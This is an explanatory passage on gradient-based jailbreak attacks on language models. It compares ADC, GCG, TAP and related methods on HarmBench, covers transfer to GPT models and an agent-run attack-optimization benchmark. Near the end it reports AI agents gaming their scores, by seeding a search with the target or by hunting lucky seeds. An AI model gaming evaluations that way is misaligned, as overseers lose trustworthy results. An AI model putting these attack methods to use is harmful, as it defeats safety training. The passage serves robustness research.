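To compare ADC+ with more attacks, Hu and colleagues ran it on HarmBench's 200 "standard" requests, which have no accompanying text or image. Seven of the eight models had ordinary training, and the eighth, Zephyr R2D2, was trained specifically to resist GCG. The table includes TAP, an attack in which a second language model writes and refines prompts in ordinary language, and Mazeika and colleagues' results for the same requests with no attack.

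| Model | No attack | GCG | TAP | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 10.5% | 56.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21.5% | 90.0% | 67.3% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 13.5% | 87.0% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 7.0% | 79.5% | 69.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 9.5% | 83.5% | 57.0% | 96.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr R2D2 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 26.5% |

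ADC+ has the highest success rate on seven of the eight models, even when the three other attacks in Hu and colleagues' comparison are included. Its largest leads are again on Llama 2. But its rate is 35.5 points lower on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than on the 7-billion one, while GCG's is only 6.5 points lower. Hu and colleagues don't explain the drop, and Mazeika and colleagues found no general link between size and robustness within a model family.

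Hu and colleagues ran only ADC+ for this comparison and copied the other attacks' results from HarmBench, but they matched HarmBench's prompt format, response length and scoring. This matters because Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens alone could change success rates by up to 30% under an older scoring method.

Other differences could still favour ADC+. If it used the scoring classifier to decide when to stop, as on AdvBench, it did something HarmBench's rules forbid. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced closed models with the open model Mixtral in attacks that depend on a second language model, such as TAP, and they warn that this can make the attacks less effective. The 96.7% figure for Qwen-14B is also doubtful, because no whole number of successes out of 200 gives that percentage. That run may have covered a different number of requests. These problems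 are probably too small to explain leads of 50 points or more, but a lead of 10 points is less certain.

### A model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues made R2D2 by fine-tuning the base model Mistral 7B against GCG attacks. A full GCG search took about 20 minutes, too long to repeat throughout training, so they kept a pool of 180 attack strings. In each of 500 training steps, they improved eight of the strings with five GCG steps, then trained the model to make the target response less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

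GCG succeeded on 90.5% of the standard requests against ordinary Zephyr and 0.0% against R2D2. R2D2 also resisted related attacks that optimize tokens, with success rates of 0.0% for AutoPrompt and GBDA and 0.1% for PEZ. Its protection was already incomplete, however, since GCG still succeeded on 21.0% of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which include background text. Hu and colleagues did not include those requests.

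ADC+ succeeded on 53 of the 200 standard requests (26.5%). Mazeika and colleagues had observed that GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2. The ADC+ result suggests that good suffixes did exist and that GCG couldn't find them within its budget. ADC+ may have used GCG in its second stage, but GCG alone found no jailbreaks, so the ADC stage must have either found them or given GCG a much better starting point. The caveats about stopping and scoring apply here too, and the preprint's figure of 35.0% suggests that the exact rate depends on details of the method.

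The training that stopped GCG protected even less against TAP, an attack in ordinary language, which succeeded on 83.0% of requests for ordinary Zephyr and 76.5% for R2D2. On Llama-2-7B, by contrast, GCG succeeded much more often than TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different kinds of attack to give general protection. The ADC+ result suggests that training against one search method may not be enough even against other attacks that optimize a suffix for the same kind of target.

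A 0% success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* similarly argues that a low success rate can greatly overstate a model's robustness when the attack optimizes for the usual target opening. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ADC's suffixes could make models more robust to specific kinds of jailbreak, but they did not test this.

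### Transfer to other models

An attacker without access to a model's weights can optimize a suffix on an open model and then try it on the target model. Hu and colleagues optimized suffixes on two Vicuna models together and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They report success rates of 90% and 52%, respectively, compared with 87% and 47% for GCG. PAIR, an attack that writes prompts in ordinary language, did worse than ADC on GPT-3.5 (60%) but better on GPT-4 (62%).

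The small margins over GCG mean little, because the GCG figures appear to come from Zou and colleagues' paper, which reports 86.6% and 46.9%. Those results are for 388 requests and an older version of GPT-3.5, and a request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Hu and colleagues used fewer requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

They also ran both methods in a more direct comparison. For each of three open models, they optimized one suffix on 20 requests and tried it on 100 new ones, with the same model and with the other two:

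| Suffix from | Method | On Llama-2-7B | On Vicuna-7B | On Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 32% | 89% | 75% |
| | ADC+ | 46% | 88% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 28% | 97% | 83% |
| | ADC+ | 38% | 99% | 88% |
| Zephyr-7B | GCG | 19% | 81% | 93% |
| | ADC+ | 15% | 86% | 96% |

ADC+ is ahead of GCG by four points on average. Its largest lead, 14 points, is for suffixes optimized on Llama 2 and tested on new requests to the same model. It is four points behind GCG when suffixes are transferred from Zephyr to Llama 2, and one point behind from Llama 2 to Vicuna. Each figure is based on only 100 requests, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues describe the two methods' transfer as quite similar. They suggest that ADC+ may have a slight advantage because GCG has difficulty finding one suffix that works on all 20 requests.

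## Later tests and methods built on ADC

The 2024 success rates depended on the search, but also on the stopping test, the classifier and the wording of the target. *Claudini*, a comparison that Panfilov, Romov and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in November, removed most of these other influences by giving 33 attack methods the same task and the same amount of computation. On average, ADC did no better than GCG.

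### Forcing random tokens

Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that made a model output 10 tokens chosen at random. Its score was the loss of the best suffix it found, so a lower score is better.

Testing with random targets isolates the optimizer's performance, because models are not trained to refuse meaningless strings, a lenient classifier cannot inflate the score, and no attack can gain from a better-worded target. Panfilov and colleagues also removed the parts of some attacks that specifically counter refusals, such as penalties on refusal phrases or extra weight on the first target token. ADC has no such parts, so it needed no changes.

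But jailbreaks differ from this task. In a fluent target such as "Sure, here is", the later words are fairly likely once the model has produced the first, whereas every token in a random target is unlikely. A jailbreak can also succeed without producing the exact target. Attacks that rely on a better objective lose their advantage in this test. A version of GCG designed to learn from a classifier's outputs averaged about 16, near the bottom, after the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of matching tokens. They warn that a low rank in this test doesn't make a method weak.

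The losses below are averages per target token. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each token, and a loss of 0.27 to about 76%.

| Model | GCG | Projected gradient descent | ADC | ADC tuned on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 5.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 7.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
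| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 5.74 |
| Average | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.47 | 6.03 |

ADC and GCG have almost equal averages, but their results differ on individual models. ADC does better than GCG on both Gemma models and Llama 3, and worse on Qwen and Llama 2. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC reaches the lowest loss of any method in the comparison, including the tuned ones. The fixed budget allows about three times as many steps on that model as on a 7-billion-parameter one, which may suit ADC's long searches.

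ADC's loss also varies about twice as much as GCG's from target to target on both Llama models. The sparsity rule is a likely reason. When a search fails to correct its errors, the mixtures stay dense, and rounding them can produce a very poor string. GCG always works on a real string and keeps improving it, so its failures tend to be milder.

For the last column, an automatic tuner tried 100 configurations of ADC on Qwen. The one it chose improved ADC on Qwen but made it worse on the other four models. Tuning GCG the same way improved it on all five models and lowered its average to 3.26. Good settings therefore seem to depend more on the model for ADC than for GCG.

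### Why ADC's 2024 lead disappeared

The contrast is sharpest on Llama-2-7B, where ADC had succeeded on 96.2% of harmful requests in 2024 and GCG on 53.8%. Several differences between the tests could explain it:

- **Task.** ADC already trailed GCG on Llama 2 in 2024 when the target was an exact string. ADC+ did not, but *Claudini* tested only ADC.
- **Measure.** A success rate treats all failures alike, while an average loss penalizes bad failures more and gives no credit for a mediocre string that happens to work.
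- **Cost.** *Claudini* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which makes ADC more expensive relative to GCG than in the 2024 count.
- **Budget.** The limit of 10 to the power 17 arithmetic operations covers at most about 300,000 forward passes on Llama-2-7B. At *Claudini*'s prices, 16 ADC starts would use them up before reaching their usual 5,000 steps.
- **Settings.** Because this implementation sets the sparsity limit with powers of 2, ten errors allow 1,024 tokens at each position. The rule in the NeurIPS paper would allow about 22,000.

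No experiment separates these effects. The two sets of results are compatible, but ADC's 2024 lead is evidence about complete attacks on harmful requests and doesn't show that ADC is a better optimizer in general.

### What AI agents built from ADC

Panfilov and colleagues also gave AI agents the library of published methods and a scoring script, and asked them to design better optimizers. Each agent wrote a new version, ran it, read the score and tried again. In the run on random targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 124 versions, and the best were modifications of ADC.

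Two of these versions tied for the lowest average loss over the five models, 1.85. The best published method averaged 2.51 after tuning, and a GCG-based version by the same agent averaged 3.55. But neither of the two best versions beat untuned GCG on Llama-2-7B or matched untuned ADC on Gemma-2-2B. In a separate run, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, arrived at the same modification of ADC as Claude, with different settings.

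The main changes help to show what limits ADC. The losses in this list come from Qwen during development:

- **Scaling the gradient.** Each layer of the model adds its output to a running signal, so gradients travel back both along that signal and through the layers. Claude borrowed a technique that weakens the path through the layers, and the resulting version reached 0.54 after tuning. It still scored 0.63 on new Qwen targets, where tuning alone had got ADC to 5.24. Much of ADC's difficulty on Qwen therefore seems to come from the gradient it follows.
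- **Summing the loss over starts.** *Claudini*'s implementation of ADC averages the loss over its parallel starts, so doubling the number of starts halves the gradient each one receives. The right learning rate therefore depends on how many starts there are. Summing the losses removes this link and makes tuning easier, but a version with only this change scored 9.11. Combined with gradient scaling and much more tuning, it reached 0.12.
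- **Rescuing stuck starts.** One version replaced random tokens in any start that had stopped improving, and reached 0.37. Another copied the best start over the worst, and reached 1.57. Starts evidently still get stuck despite ADC's momentum, though neither remedy beat the version that reached 0.12.
- **Replacing the sparsity rule.** One version gave each position its own limit, based on how evenly its weight was spread, and scored 12.1. Another used rounded tokens in the forward pass and lowered a temperature on a preset schedule, and scored 11.9. A model guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.9.

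The failed replacements are only weak evidence for tying sparsity to the number of errors, because Claude tried each one once and didn't tune it. Hu and colleagues had not compared this approach with a preset schedule.

Random targets also had a loophole. Because the suffix was longer than the target, an agent running GPT-5.5 could start the search from a suffix that already contained the target. This version had a loss of only 0.04 on new Qwen targets, but the low loss didn't come from a better optimizer, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison.

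Optimizers designed by agents also outperformed tuned published methods in attacks on a safety classifier and on a model hardened against injected instructions. The optimizers used on the classifier were derived from GCG, not ADC. Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' designs, which mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas.

### Changing what the attack aims for

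Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) improved GCG by changing both its target and its search in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. Their method, I-GCG, targets a response in which the model describes its own answer as harmful before giving it. The search can replace several tokens at each step and starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request.

I-GCG succeeded on all 50 of the AdvBench requests tested, on each of four models. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded on 54% of them. Each of I-GCG's three changes raised that rate on its own: the new target to 82%, replacing several tokens to 72%, and the better starting point to 68%. With all three, the average search took 55 steps instead of 510, apparently not counting the search for the starting suffix.

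The comparison did not include ADC, so these results don't show that I-GCG is better. ADC's 96.2% success rate was measured on all 520 requests, with a different judge and random starting points. Without its special starting point, I-GCG's success rate was 82%. *Claudini* lists I-GCG's search procedure as MC-GCG and uses the name I-GCG for another method. Without the new target and starting point, MC-GCG averaged 3.88 on random targets, modestly better than ADC and GCG.

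TAO-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, changes its objective during the search. At first, it makes the target opening more likely and typical refusals after it less likely. Once the model's output closely resembles the opening, the attack penalizes whatever the model writes next, because that continuation has not yet been judged harmful. TAO-Attack also selects candidate tokens first by how well they align with the gradient, then by how far away they are. It succeeded on every request on three models, in a comparison that again did not include ADC. *Claudini* kept only the new way of choosing tokens, which averaged 3.26. This method therefore appears to help even without the new objective.

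Both papers respond to the risk that a model will produce the affirmative opening and then refuse. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) met a related problem in *Functional Homotopy* when they fine-tuned models on such openings. The models learned to produce the opening and little else, which a judge could reject as harmless.

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Geisler and colleagues argue more generally that a suffix can make an affirmative opening very likely without making a harmful answer likely. Their method generates several answers, scores their harmfulness with a classifier, and adjusts the suffix to make high-scoring answers more probable. It therefore optimizes for harmfulness, which researchers later measure when they evaluate the attack.

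The objection applies to only part of ADC. ADC tests whether each rounded string jailbreaks the model, so a misleading opening alone should not count as a success. But the target still determines the gradient and the sparsity limit, so the search can optimize for an opening that leads to a refusal and narrow its mixtures as it does so. Replacing the target with a classifier's score would not be a simple fix, because ADC needs target tokens to count the errors that set its sparsity limit.

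### Other ways to make the search easier

Like ADC, Wang and colleagues' method moves from an easier problem to a harder one, but it does so by changing the model. The researchers first fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests, saving copies during training. The attack then finds a suffix for a heavily altered copy and uses it as the starting point for a copy closer to the original, repeating this step until it reaches the original model.

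Wang and colleagues tested this method on 200 requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench. After 1,000 steps, it had succeeded on 99.5% for Llama-2-7B and 76.5% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 63.5% and 59.0% for GCG. It chose replacement tokens at random instead of using a token gradient, so the sequence of fine-tuned copies probably accounts for most of the gain. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model and store these copies. The step counts don't include that work. The paper cites ADC but doesn't test it.

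Their paper also measures how well GCG's gradient predicts the loss after a swap, this time for jailbreaks. For 20 requests, they tried every token in the vocabulary at four positions of the suffix and compared the tokens' true ranking by loss with the gradient's ranking. A random ranking scored 0.50, while the gradient's scored 0.506 on Llama 2 and 0.517 on Llama 3.

Despite these small differences, the gradient clearly justified its computing time on Llama 2, though not on Llama 3. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 53.5% of requests after 500 steps, while an otherwise similar search with random swaps succeeded on 37.5% after 1,000 steps, which took slightly more time. On Llama 3, the same comparison gave 44.5% for GCG and 47.0% for random swaps. These measurements concern gradients at real tokens, so they don't show how informative ADC's gradients are at mixtures of tokens.

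Wang and colleagues also prove that finding the best input is NP-hard if nothing is known about the model. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every such problem efficiently. An attack therefore has to exploit some structure in real models, and ADC relies on their outputs changing smoothly as the mixture of input tokens changes.

Soft-GCG uses the same smoothness, but through the softmax, which ADC avoids. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) describes the method, which uses random Gumbel-softmax mixtures with a falling temperature. This is much like GBDA, a 2021 relaxation that did poorly as a jailbreak in earlier tests. At the end, Soft-GCG picks the highest-scoring token at each position instead of sampling.

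On Llama-2-7B, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and had a higher success rate. But Cakar and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. In another experiment in their paper, 76% of answers to a GCG suffix passed this test, while HarmBench's classifier counted none as successes. Even without a suffix, 39% of answers passed the phrase test. The speed gain is plausible, since Soft-GCG skips the hundreds of candidate tests GCG runs at every step, but its success rate isn't comparable with ADC's.

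The Soft-GCG results also don't show whether avoiding a softmax was the right choice for ADC. The strongest reason for avoiding one was that tokens cut to zero could never return, and Soft-GCG makes no such cuts. Its random noise may also give tokens with low weights another chance. Cakar and colleagues did not compare Soft-GCG with ADC or with a version that updates the weights directly. On Google's Gemma 3 models, Soft-GCG's measured success rate fell from 57.7% with 1 billion parameters to 33.6% with 4 billion and zero with 12 billion. The researchers could not tell how much of the resistance came from safety training and how much from Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which makes the search larger.

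*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) has a counterpart to ADC's parallel starts. It keeps GCG's kind of step but runs many short searches, then selects some of the resulting suffixes to continue optimizing.

### Tuning attacks to test defenses

On Qwen, tuning reduced ADC's average loss from 8.62 to 5.24, and one agent-designed version reached 0.27. A defense that withstands only the default version of a published attack may therefore fail after a few days of tuning. Panfilov and colleagues argue that developers should treat attacks tuned by AI agents as the minimum test for any claim of robustness.

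Testers also need to tune the attack on the model they are defending, because an attack tuned on another model can make a defense look stronger than it is. The configuration that cut ADC's loss on Qwen by 39% raised it on Llama-2-7B by 64%. Each agent run used five A100 processors and an ordinary subscription costing between $20 and $200. Many research groups could therefore run such tests.

In one run, after Claude had run out of real improvements, it began searching for lucky random seeds and starting from the best suffix of earlier runs. Its development score improved greatly, but the gains did not carry over to new targets. Testers should therefore fix the compute budget and keep some targets hidden from the agent until the final evaluation.
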